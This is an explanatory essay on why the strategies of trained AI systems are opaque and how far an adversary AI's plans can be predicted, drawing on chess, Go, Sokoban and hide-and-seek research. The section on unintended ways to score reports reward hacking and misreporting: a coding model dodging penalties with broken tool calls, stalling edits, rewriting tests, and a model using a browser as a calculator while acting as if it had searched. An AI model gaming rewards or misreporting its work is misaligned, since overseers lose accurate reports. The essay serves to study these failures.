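# Why the strategies of trained AI systems are opaque, and how far an AI adversary's plans can be predicted

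## Learned strategies, hand-written strategies and what there is to predict

AI systems that play chess, write software or steer drones today usually run on a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a score for the network to do well on, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers, changing them a little at a time to improve the score. The resulting system can be extremely good at its task. But nobody wrote down the strategy it follows, and the numbers aren't labelled, so people often can't find out what the system will do, or why, by examining the numbers.

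That is awkward when the system works for you and worse when it is an adversary. An adversary here is a system whose actions work against the party trying to predict it, whether a state directs it or it acts on its own. A military staff or a security team facing such a system would like to foresee its plans. How well they can do so depends on what they want to predict and what makes it hard to predict. Chess is a useful example because people have built superhuman chess programs both by writing rules and by training networks, and have published how they built both kinds.

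### Two chess programs

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in 1997. Like most strong chess programs, it had two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search played out possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Since a search can rarely reach the end of the game, the evaluation scored each position where the search stopped. The machine then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent made the best replies.

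Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine's evaluation as essentially a sum. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, each with a value, and the machine added up the values. One table, for example, covered rooks on files (the columns of the board). For each file the chip checked five things: whether an enemy pawn stood on it, which of four kinds of obstacle was in the way, whether the machine had a pawn of its own there, whether zero, one or two of its rooks stood clear of its own pawns, and how close the file was to the centre, on a four-point scale. That gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and the table held a value for each that the designers could look up. A pawn with a chance to capture an enemy pawn counted as half transparent, so a rook behind it got about half the credit for an open file. The designers report that this feature was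 critical in the second game against Kasparov.

People had reasons for these rules. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and a number of the features the team added before the rematch addressed specific faults seen in those games and in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. People chose and tuned the large majority of the features, but the evaluation had 8,150 settable parameters, and in two instances the team used automated tools. With one of them, the team found that the hand-set values for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low.

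AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, has no such tables. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no list of patterns to look for. Its neural network takes in a position s and returns a probability for each possible move (together, p) and an estimate v of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. This is written (p, v) = f_θ(s), where f is the network and θ stands for all its adjustable numbers.

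The numbers in θ are the network's parameters, or weights. They start out random, and the layer sizes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, imply that there are more than 20 million of them. The policy is the rule, stored in the trained network, that turns what the system observes into what it does. AlphaZero's policy turns a position into move probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for the results of its own actions rather than from examples of the right answer. AlphaZero is rewarded only at the end of a game. It trains through self-play, in which the program plays both sides, and it played 44 million games of chess this way. Before each move in those games, it searches by running 800 simulated continuations, using p and v to focus on promising lines.

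The training objective is the score that training raises. Silver and colleagues write it the other way up, as an error l that training lowers:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of a game, π is the set of move probabilities from the search, and c is a constant. The first term grows when the network misjudged the result. The second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. The third only keeps the parameters small. Nothing in the formula refers to rooks, pawns or kings. Each training step adjusts θ slightly to lower l, and 700,000 steps took nine hours on a large amount of hardware.

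A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of text. If it is given the written record of a chess game that stops after twenty moves, it gives probabilities for what comes next, most likely a twenty-first move. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code that passes tests. Its policy turns text into more text or computer commands.

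In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that then used a handcrafted evaluation, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that much of its strength came from its network's evaluation of positions rather than the volume of calculation. Stockfish's developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and Stockfish 18, from 2026, pairs a neural network with a search that can examine more than 500 million positions a second.

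AlphaZero may well contain something like the rule about rooks on files. McGrath and colleagues took concepts such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish's old hand-made evaluation, and found that they could reconstruct many of them from the network's internal activity, though the reconstructions tended to be incomplete. But we can't trace what the network learned back to a reason, as we can with a hand-written rule. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) draws this contrast for science, where researchers can check a hand-made feature against the considerations of their discipline, while a machine-constructed one may have no clear meaning for any specialist. The same training method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but the strategies it produces don't transfer between games. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that has learned shogi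 cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's chess strategy is stored in one particular set of 20-odd million numbers, so reading the code its engineers wrote won't reveal it.

### Three things called a black box

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not the connection between them. People often call neural networks black boxes, and they mean at least three different things by it.

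People who want to understand a system often have no access to its parameters or code. A company that offers its model through a website keeps the parameters on its own servers, and an army will not share its software with a rival. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists restricted access as one of the sources of black boxes that do not come from the nature of the model. An adversary's system is normally inaccessible in this way, and the long-established remedies are espionage, leaks and negotiated inspection.

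Someone who obtained all of a system's parameters would be in the same position as its developers. As Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes, developers typically have the parameter values, but for many people those values are the wrong kind of thing to explain behaviour with. Opacity is the best word for this condition, in which people can inspect every parameter and still not know what the system will do or why. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish between not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes and not understanding how training arrived at that function. They trace the second difficulty to three features of training: sensitivity to the random starting values, feedback from each adjustment to the next, and sensitivity to the data. Their argument covers networks that learn from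 labelled examples. Training by self-play seems, if anything, harder to understand, because the network helps to produce its own data.

Researchers can still partly explain how some trained networks work. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They examined all 96 channels of its internal state by hand and could label 75, but not the other 21.

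Deep Blue shows a different problem. Its designers had access to the machine and understood it, but they still had to run it to learn its next move. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) includes among its definitions the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's notion of simulatability, the ability to execute a model in one's own mind. Deep Blue fails that test because it searched far too many positions. In its longer searches against Kasparov it averaged 126 million a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A person checking one every second without a break would need around 700 years. A second Deep Blue would help predict the first one's moves, but not perfectly, because timing among the hundreds of processors could affect the search, so two runs on the same position might differ.

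As Deep Blue shows, hand-written rules help a forecaster less than one might hope. A system can also be opaque and still quite predictable, like a network that has sorted the same kind of letters correctly for ten years. It therefore makes sense to treat predictability and understandability as separate questions, as Holland Michel (2020) does for military AI in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute.

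### Four things to predict

One may want to predict an adversary's goal (what it steers towards), its abilities (what it could bring about), its next action, or the final result. Predicting one of these helps less with predicting the others than people tend to expect.

The makers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which move their program would make on each turn, as Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out. They could predict that it would try to win, and it did win. The standard tool for forecasting chess results has the same character. Silver and colleagues estimate the chance that player a beats player b as

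p(a defeats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(c(e(b) − e(a))))

where e is a player's Elo rating, a number worked out from past results, and c is a constant. Equal ratings give one half, and a growing lead pushes the figure towards 1. No move appears anywhere in the formula. In one of the published games against Stockfish, AlphaZero took a pawn with its bishop on move 30 and came out of the exchanges having given up a piece for that pawn. By move 52 it had won. Somebody with good ratings in hand could have bet confidently against a Stockfish victory, and the ratings would have been no use at all for naming the bishop move.

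An observer can also sometimes predict the next action without being able to predict the outcome. A chess player in check may have only one legal move. Anyone who knows the rules can then predict that move with certainty, but learns nothing from it about how strong the player is or who will win.

A forecaster who knows exactly how strong a player is still cannot be sure of the result. AlphaZero was clearly the stronger player in that match, yet it drew 72 of the 100 games and won only 3 of the 50 it played as Black, so a prediction that it would win a particular game would usually have been wrong. The forecaster also cannot infer a system's goal from its ability. Deep Blue had a table called contempt, which could make it prefer or avoid draws depending on the opponent and the state of the match, while its chips and skill stayed the same. Knowing the goal is not enough to infer ability either.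 AlphaZero had the same training objective in its first minute, when its parameters were random, as in its ninth hour.

### Why predictions fail

Chess is kind to the forecaster in one respect, which is that the rules say what counts as winning. Other adversaries come with no such guarantee, and that is one of five separate causes of a failed prediction:

- The parameters are unread: the strategy sits in numbers that nobody has managed to translate.
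- The goal is unknown: training raised one score, and the system may steer towards something else that happened to go along with it.
- The adversary has superior skill: a forecaster who could always name a stronger player's moves could play as well as that player, though he may still be confident of the result (the combination that goes by the name of Vingean uncertainty).
- The adversary acts at random on purpose: it follows what game theorists call a mixed strategy, choosing among actions with set probabilities, and even complete knowledge of it yields only odds.
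- The adversary reacts to the predictor: it learns of the forecast, or guesses it, and does something else.

Any of these can be present without the others. Deep Blue's moves surprised people even though it had no unread parameters and no hidden goal. AlphaZero sampled its first thirty half-moves at random in self-play to vary its training games, but in match play it took the move that its search had visited most. The randomness therefore came from how DeepMind ran the program, not from the network. A surprise also does not prove superior skill. Yampolskiy relays the observation that a system less competent than people overall may still be unpredictable to them if it looks for strategies where people have difficulty looking.

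Deep Blue's own team may have encountered a case of reaction in the 1997 match against Kasparov. They prepared openings especially for him, but none of that preparation came up in the match. Campbell and colleagues do not explain why. A player who knows that a team of grandmasters has been studying his games has an obvious reason to avoid his usual openings, though Kasparov may simply have wanted to play others.

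## How training produces a strategy that nobody wrote

AlphaZero's training objective has no term for rooks or king safety, yet training produced a strong strategy. How this can happen is easier to see in a much smaller system. The method below, policy gradient, is a common form of reinforcement learning. It makes an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one.

### One update by hand

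Take a system that can do only two things, A or B. It stores a number for each, called a preference and written h, and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(h_a) / (exp(h_A) + exp(h_B))

The system picks an action at random with these probabilities, receives a reward R, and then changes both preferences. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the usual estimate of which way to move them. With a learning rate α, which sets the size of the step, the update is

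h_a ← h_a + α (R − b)(I_a − π(a))

Here I_a is 1 for the action the system took and 0 for the other. The baseline b is an estimate of the average reward, so a result counts as good only if its reward exceeds b.

Suppose both preferences are 0, α is 1 and b is 0. Each action has a probability of 0.50. The system happens to pick B and gets a reward of 1. B's preference becomes 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, and A's becomes 0 + 1 × 1 × (0 − 0.50) = −0.5. B's new probability is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)), or 0.73. If the system picks B again and gets another reward of 1, B's probability rises to 0.82. If the first reward had been −1, B's probability would have fallen to 0.27.

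This calculation used only two facts about the world: the system took B, and the reward was 1. The update would have been the same whether B worked because it was a good idea, because the scoring had a flaw, or by luck, so it doesn't record why B worked.

A neural network doesn't keep a separate preference for each action in each situation. It computes the preferences from its parameters θ, and the update becomes

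θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇_θ log π(a | s)

The last part is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry measures how much a slight increase in that parameter would raise the (log) probability of action a in situation s. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates that a return of +1 moves the parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, and a return of −1 moves them in the opposite direction. The network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a step based on one chess position also slightly changes what it does in others. After millions of such steps, nobody can say which experience a given parameter reflects.

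Most tasks also take many actions, and the reward often comes only at the end. In the simplest version of the method, every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the company's coding model, describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or fragments of text. One faulty command among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore added a second kind of training that inserts a short hint where the model went wrong and trains the model to act as it would have acted with the hint.

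### What a score on results leaves open

In the two-action example, suppose that A would also have earned 1. B received the boost because the system tried it first, and if it had tried A first, the numbers would be reversed. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the general case, in which any number of good actions each earn 1 and a single bad action earns 0. The reward steers the system away from the bad action but gives it no reason to prefer one good action to another.

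Two policies can earn the same reward in training and then behave differently where the reward never applied. In a harmless example from OpenAI, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and later models mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which the designers wanted to use playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without either word.

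The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. A policy that mentioned goblins only in that setting would have earned the same reward as one that mentioned them everywhere. Training produced something closer to the policy that mentioned them everywhere, because as mentions of the creatures rose under the Nerdy personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. One likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters in both settings. Another is that OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, and many of these contained goblins, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

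### Move 37 and box surfing

The best-known strategy that nobody wrote is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that move 37 of the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone AlphaGo had placed was in exactly the right place to help it.

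Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes one network that selected moves, another that predicted the winner, and a search. The program learned first from thousands of games between human experts and then from games against versions of itself. DeepMind designed this system and its training, but nobody specified the move or any principle that recommended it. People often misread the figure usually quoted for the move, one in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, explains in a quotation on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. A forecaster who relied on how experts play would have all but ruled the move out.

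Still, a human can be just as surprising. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win, also had a one in 10,000 chance of being played.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of strategies that appeared in a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The players could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the reverse. Players lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. Players received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

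At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders had begun dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything.

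The ride worked because the designers had written a rule that let a player push itself along whether or not it stood on the ground, so a player that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The designers knew the rule in full but had not foreseen this use of it. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies that baffle their programmers.

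The researchers could still recognise each strategy once they saw it, and they name all six stages. They found the progression fairly robust as long as they varied the layout of the game during training. Someone who had watched one such run would have had a decent chance of predicting the strategies in the next, without reading the network's 1.6 million parameters. A forecaster can't usually rerun an adversary's training, but might be able to study a similar system trained in a similar way.

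### Unintended ways to score

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. Cursor has published two unusually clear examples from 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to avoid the negative reward by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

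The update can lead Composer to make broken calls even if the model never works out that they avoid a penalty, although Jackson and colleagues write that it figured this out and did it deliberately. Suppose, as a simplification of Cursor's real procedure, that on some hard task Composer makes either a valid attempt, which fails and earns −1, or a broken call, which Cursor discards. With the numbers from the two-action example, one failed attempt lowers the probability of a valid attempt from 0.50 to 0.27 and so raises the probability of a broken call to 0.73. A broken call changes neither probability. Broken calls can therefore become Composer's usual response to the task without ever earning a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

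In the second, subtler example, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Good programmers sometimes do that too, which is presumably why nobody had thought to penalise it. But the reward never came to favour editing again, and without intervention the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

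Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because users complain when a tool stops working. In a simulated task, a model that cheats "simply posts a higher score". Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on such tasks. It removed a feature from a program, asked the model to rebuild it, and used tests to check the result. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the description of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, converting the compiled program back into readable code, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Code recovered this way would pass the tests just as honestly rebuilt code would, but the method is useless in a project with no leftover files.

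Controlled experiments have reproduced this pattern. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model began to rewrite the tests meant to check its code without being prompted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on such tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model also deceived users about its tools more often, while a comparison model did so less often. The cheating model still scored 0% on the paper's main test for broader misbehaviour, so the spread beyond cheating was limited.

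The frequency of reward hacking varies enormously. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), it reached 49.8% on coding tasks once the exploit had turned up in training. In ordinary ChatGPT use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured about 35 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). In these cases, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The first figure comes from a setting where a known exploit was available, so it does not show how often deployed models cheat.

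### How far "not hard-coded" is true

Designers do not hard-code the strategy of such a system, but they choose nearly everything around it, including the architecture, the data, the reward and the actions that the system can take. For hide-and-seek, they also wrote the physics. The common claim that the behaviour of these systems is not hard-coded obscures those choices.

Some of these choices support firm predictions. A seeker in that game will never unlock a box that a hider has locked, however long it trains, because the program doesn't allow it. The penalty for leaving the area supports a weaker prediction, because a seeker might still stray if it gained enough. Limits on what a system can do are therefore a better basis for prediction than rewards, provided the limits hold. Designers can easily misjudge what they have permitted, as box surfing shows.

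Besides its parameters, which nobody wrote, a chatbot runs on instructions that people write in plain language. When OpenAI's staff found that GPT-5.5 still often mentioned goblins in the company's coding tool, they added a line to its instructions to suppress the mentions.

The data matter most for language models. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.4 include material from the public internet, partner organisations, users and human trainers. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that developers also train a model on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, before reinforcement learning begins.

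### Whether human data makes a system predictable

Reinforcement learning works mainly on things that the model already does now and then, because a system can't be rewarded for an action it never tries. If only one action is rewarded, and its reward is 1, the average push on its preference is π(a)(1 − π(a)), where π(a) is the action's probability. That is 0.25 for an action with a probability of one half, and about 0.0001 for one with a probability of one in 10,000. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) makes the related point that in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, an action's current probability scales the step. A language model's first habits come from people, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps it closer to those habits. AlphaZero did not start with habits learned from people.

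The examples fit this quite well, since any programmer would recognise tampering with the tests, or asking a question to put off a risky change. Go provides a contrasting case. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*), and within a day it overtook a version trained on them. The researchers suggested that its strategy might be "qualitatively different to human play", in a passage quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). *A ceiling for human expertise* reports, based on one of their graphs, that the network's favourite move matched the human professional's in at most about half of positions. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since professionals don't all choose the same move either.

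But this argument has limits. AlphaGo learned first from human games and still played move 37. Self-play can also produce familiar behaviour in familiar surroundings, and the hiders' use of boxes was easy to understand. Human text records a vast number of strategies, including most known ways to cheat, so it helps a forecaster list candidate strategies but is much less help in picking the one that training will favour.

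Keeping a model close to its human starting point can also remove most of the benefit of training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a stronger penalty for departing from the starting policy suppressed reward hacking but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained base model. The paper's own method suppressed the hacking and kept the accuracy gain, but an adversary's developers may not use it.

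People may also be writing a smaller share of the training material. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version, and the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread partly through text that the models themselves had written.

Even when researchers know about a habit, its frequency can be hard to predict. Before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues had it respond to real conversations from an earlier model's users, and predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulated setting and the real one, which better engineering might remove. They also had access to OpenAI's model and its users' conversations, which a rival would normally lack.

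## Plans found inside networks that play games

OpenAI forecast calculator hacking by watching what its model did. Someone with a network's parameters could instead look inside it for a plan, a sequence of future actions that the network represents before it acts. Researchers have found plans in several networks that play games, though a network might also get good results without planning, from a huge number of reflexes that depend only on the present situation. Some language models also seem to plan internally, but game-playing networks are easier to study because researchers can check what the right move was. Researchers have also found a chess network that works out the winning move and then plays a different one.

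### Reading a route off the board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around an 8 × 8 grid with walls, pushing four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. The network had no built-in way to predict what a move would lead to. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. For every square of the grid, each layer stores 32 numbers, which carry over from one move to the next.

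Bush and colleagues reasoned that if the network planned, it might record what was going to happen on each square. They tested this with probes, which are simple models trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. Each probe took the 32 numbers for a square and predicted one of five outcomes: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. Other probes did the same for the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. With 32 numbers and five outcomes, a probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did far worse.

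When Bush and colleagues drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed while the network was computing. In one puzzle, an obvious route appeared first, but it was blocked, so a longer one replaced it. The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 puzzles. During the pause, the decoded routes became steadily better predictions of the player's later actions.

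A probe can pick up information that a network stores but never uses. The researchers therefore made interventions, deliberate changes to the internal activity that test what it causes. Each probe contains a list of 32 numbers, w, for each of its five answers. Adding that list to the activity g of a square,

g′ = g + w

should make the network treat the answer as true of that square. The team built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for a direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long way round in 98.8% of attempts, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%.

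Random lists of similar size achieved the same in 27.8% of attempts for the short route and 4.1% for the box. The short-route rate varied greatly from one random list to the next, which suggests that some fairly arbitrary disturbances can turn the player away from that route, so the box result is clearer evidence. Both results come from 25 designs of each type, which the team rotated and reflected to make 200 levels.

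### How the network builds the route

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a separately trained network of the same type and found that they hardly needed probes. The network stores its numbers in 96 grids, or channels, each matching the board. In many channels, a high number on a square simply means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. For example, one channel has high numbers on the squares from which a box will go right, and another on those from which it will go down.

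There are 59 of these path channels, counting those for the player's movements and those that combine several directions. Another 16 channels mark things like the targets or the next action, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. The network uses both because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. A long-range channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and the information then passes to a short-range channel.

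The network builds a route from both ends. It updates its values with kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square and its neighbours. Some kernels switch on path channels next to the boxes and the targets. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than kernels that turn a corner, so the route stays straight for as long as possible.

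When a route runs into a wall, the network produces a negative number there. The kernels that extended the route then carry the negative number back along it, which erases the last stretch and lets another direction replace it. If two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one remains.

If this account of dead ends is right, a network without the negative numbers should get stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at a wall to be positive in one large level, and the network's plan then went through the wall. They repeated the change on cases from 512 levels. It prevented the erasing 85.1% of the time in long-range channels but only 48.9% in short-range ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

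They also tested whether the network needs its stored plan. At each step they wiped what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from a single view of the board. This cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%. Some of that difference arises because there are more path channels, but wiping only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

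Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, developed the same types of channels and kernels. An automatic count found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each. The wiping experiment covered only the original network, so the evidence that the others depend on their channels is less direct. The similarity is still encouraging for forecasters, because different starting values could have led to different mechanisms.

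Knowing the mechanism can also reveal a preference that an observer would probably get wrong. The network seems to prefer whichever route joins up first. That is normally the short one, and the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so the network looks as if it prefers short routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's stored activity, each two squares from completion, the network chose the route of length 13 over the route of length 7.

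The player sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how the network determines when to switch. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban has no opponent. For games with an opponent, the best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's method and combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search to find out whether it used look-ahead, meaning computation inside the network that represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate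 list of numbers for each square of the board.

In one example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The knight move makes little sense unless one foresees the rook move. The researchers made a second board that differed only on the square h6 and ran the network on both. They then copied the internal activity for one square, at one layer, from the altered board into the run on the original board. If the network's confidence in the knight move drops sharply, the activity that was replaced must have held information necessary for choosing that move.

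In an early layer, the square that mattered most was h6, where the boards differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would later land, and in late layers it was g6. The same pattern held on average across about 22,500 puzzles. Copying the landing square of White's second move at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares in each puzzle was equivalent, on average, to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

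A component in the twelfth layer often transfers information from the later landing square to the earlier one. It uses numbers that set how much each square receives from each other square, and the whole network has about 1.5 million of them. Setting just one to zero caused a drop equivalent to 50% to 18% or worse in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe trained to find the landing square of White's second move before White had made the first was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

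The 92% doesn't apply to ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that had a single best line and that this network solved but a weaker one did not. They chose these puzzles because look-ahead was most likely to show up in them. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead a chess network looks and whether it considers alternative lines. The analysis covers lines of up to seven moves, four by one side and three replies. The signal for the seventh move is weak, but stronger than in an untrained network. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good continuations, where the network gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of a later move in one continuation often made the network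 more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it weighs both.

The component that transfers information back matters most when the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. A forecaster could perhaps accept that uncertainty if the network always played the move its look-ahead produced.

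### Forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move the same Leela network would play if it stopped early. They ran the layers up to a certain point, switched off the contributions of all later layers, and let the output stage choose a move. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer produced the winning move, but the complete network played a different one. They call these forgotten puzzles.

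The researchers collected 8,648 such positions by applying the filters of the earlier look-ahead study but keeping failures instead of successes. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when given the position where that move was due. The network could therefore handle the rest of the winning line and failed only at the start. In 45.6% of the positions the line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

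The look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. The landing square of the player's second move has the same unusual importance as in solved puzzles, and probes can decode that move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. The network also has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate is more favorable to the player after the right move than after the move the network chose. The researchers made this comparison by setting up the position after each move, whereas the network picks its move from the current position alone.

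So what overrides the right move? In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, they used terms from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For a concept c, they calculated

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) Δc_m

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the network would give to move m if it stopped at layer ℓ, and Δc_m is how much the move changes the concept's value. The sum runs over all legal moves, so Δc_ℓ is the change to expect if the network played from that layer. Early and middle layers leaned towards threatening the opponent and exposing the opponent's king. Late layers put increasing weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

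The researchers then shifted the internal activity at the second-to-last layer in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But in the general set, the changed network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change therefore does more than cancel an override, and the 71.7% may overstate how much of the forgetting is due to caution. The researchers tested causes in only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too.

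The last layer, where much of the override happens, improves the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1670. Most sacrifices in normal games are presumably bad, so caution helps during training, but it carries over to rare positions where it doesn't help.

The training objective did not reward caution in these positions. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the right move. The complete engine, which includes search, also finds the right move if it has enough time. It needs more search than it would with the second-last layer's move probabilities, because it starts with a low probability for the sacrifice. On puzzles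 that the network solves anyway, however, the last layer saves time.

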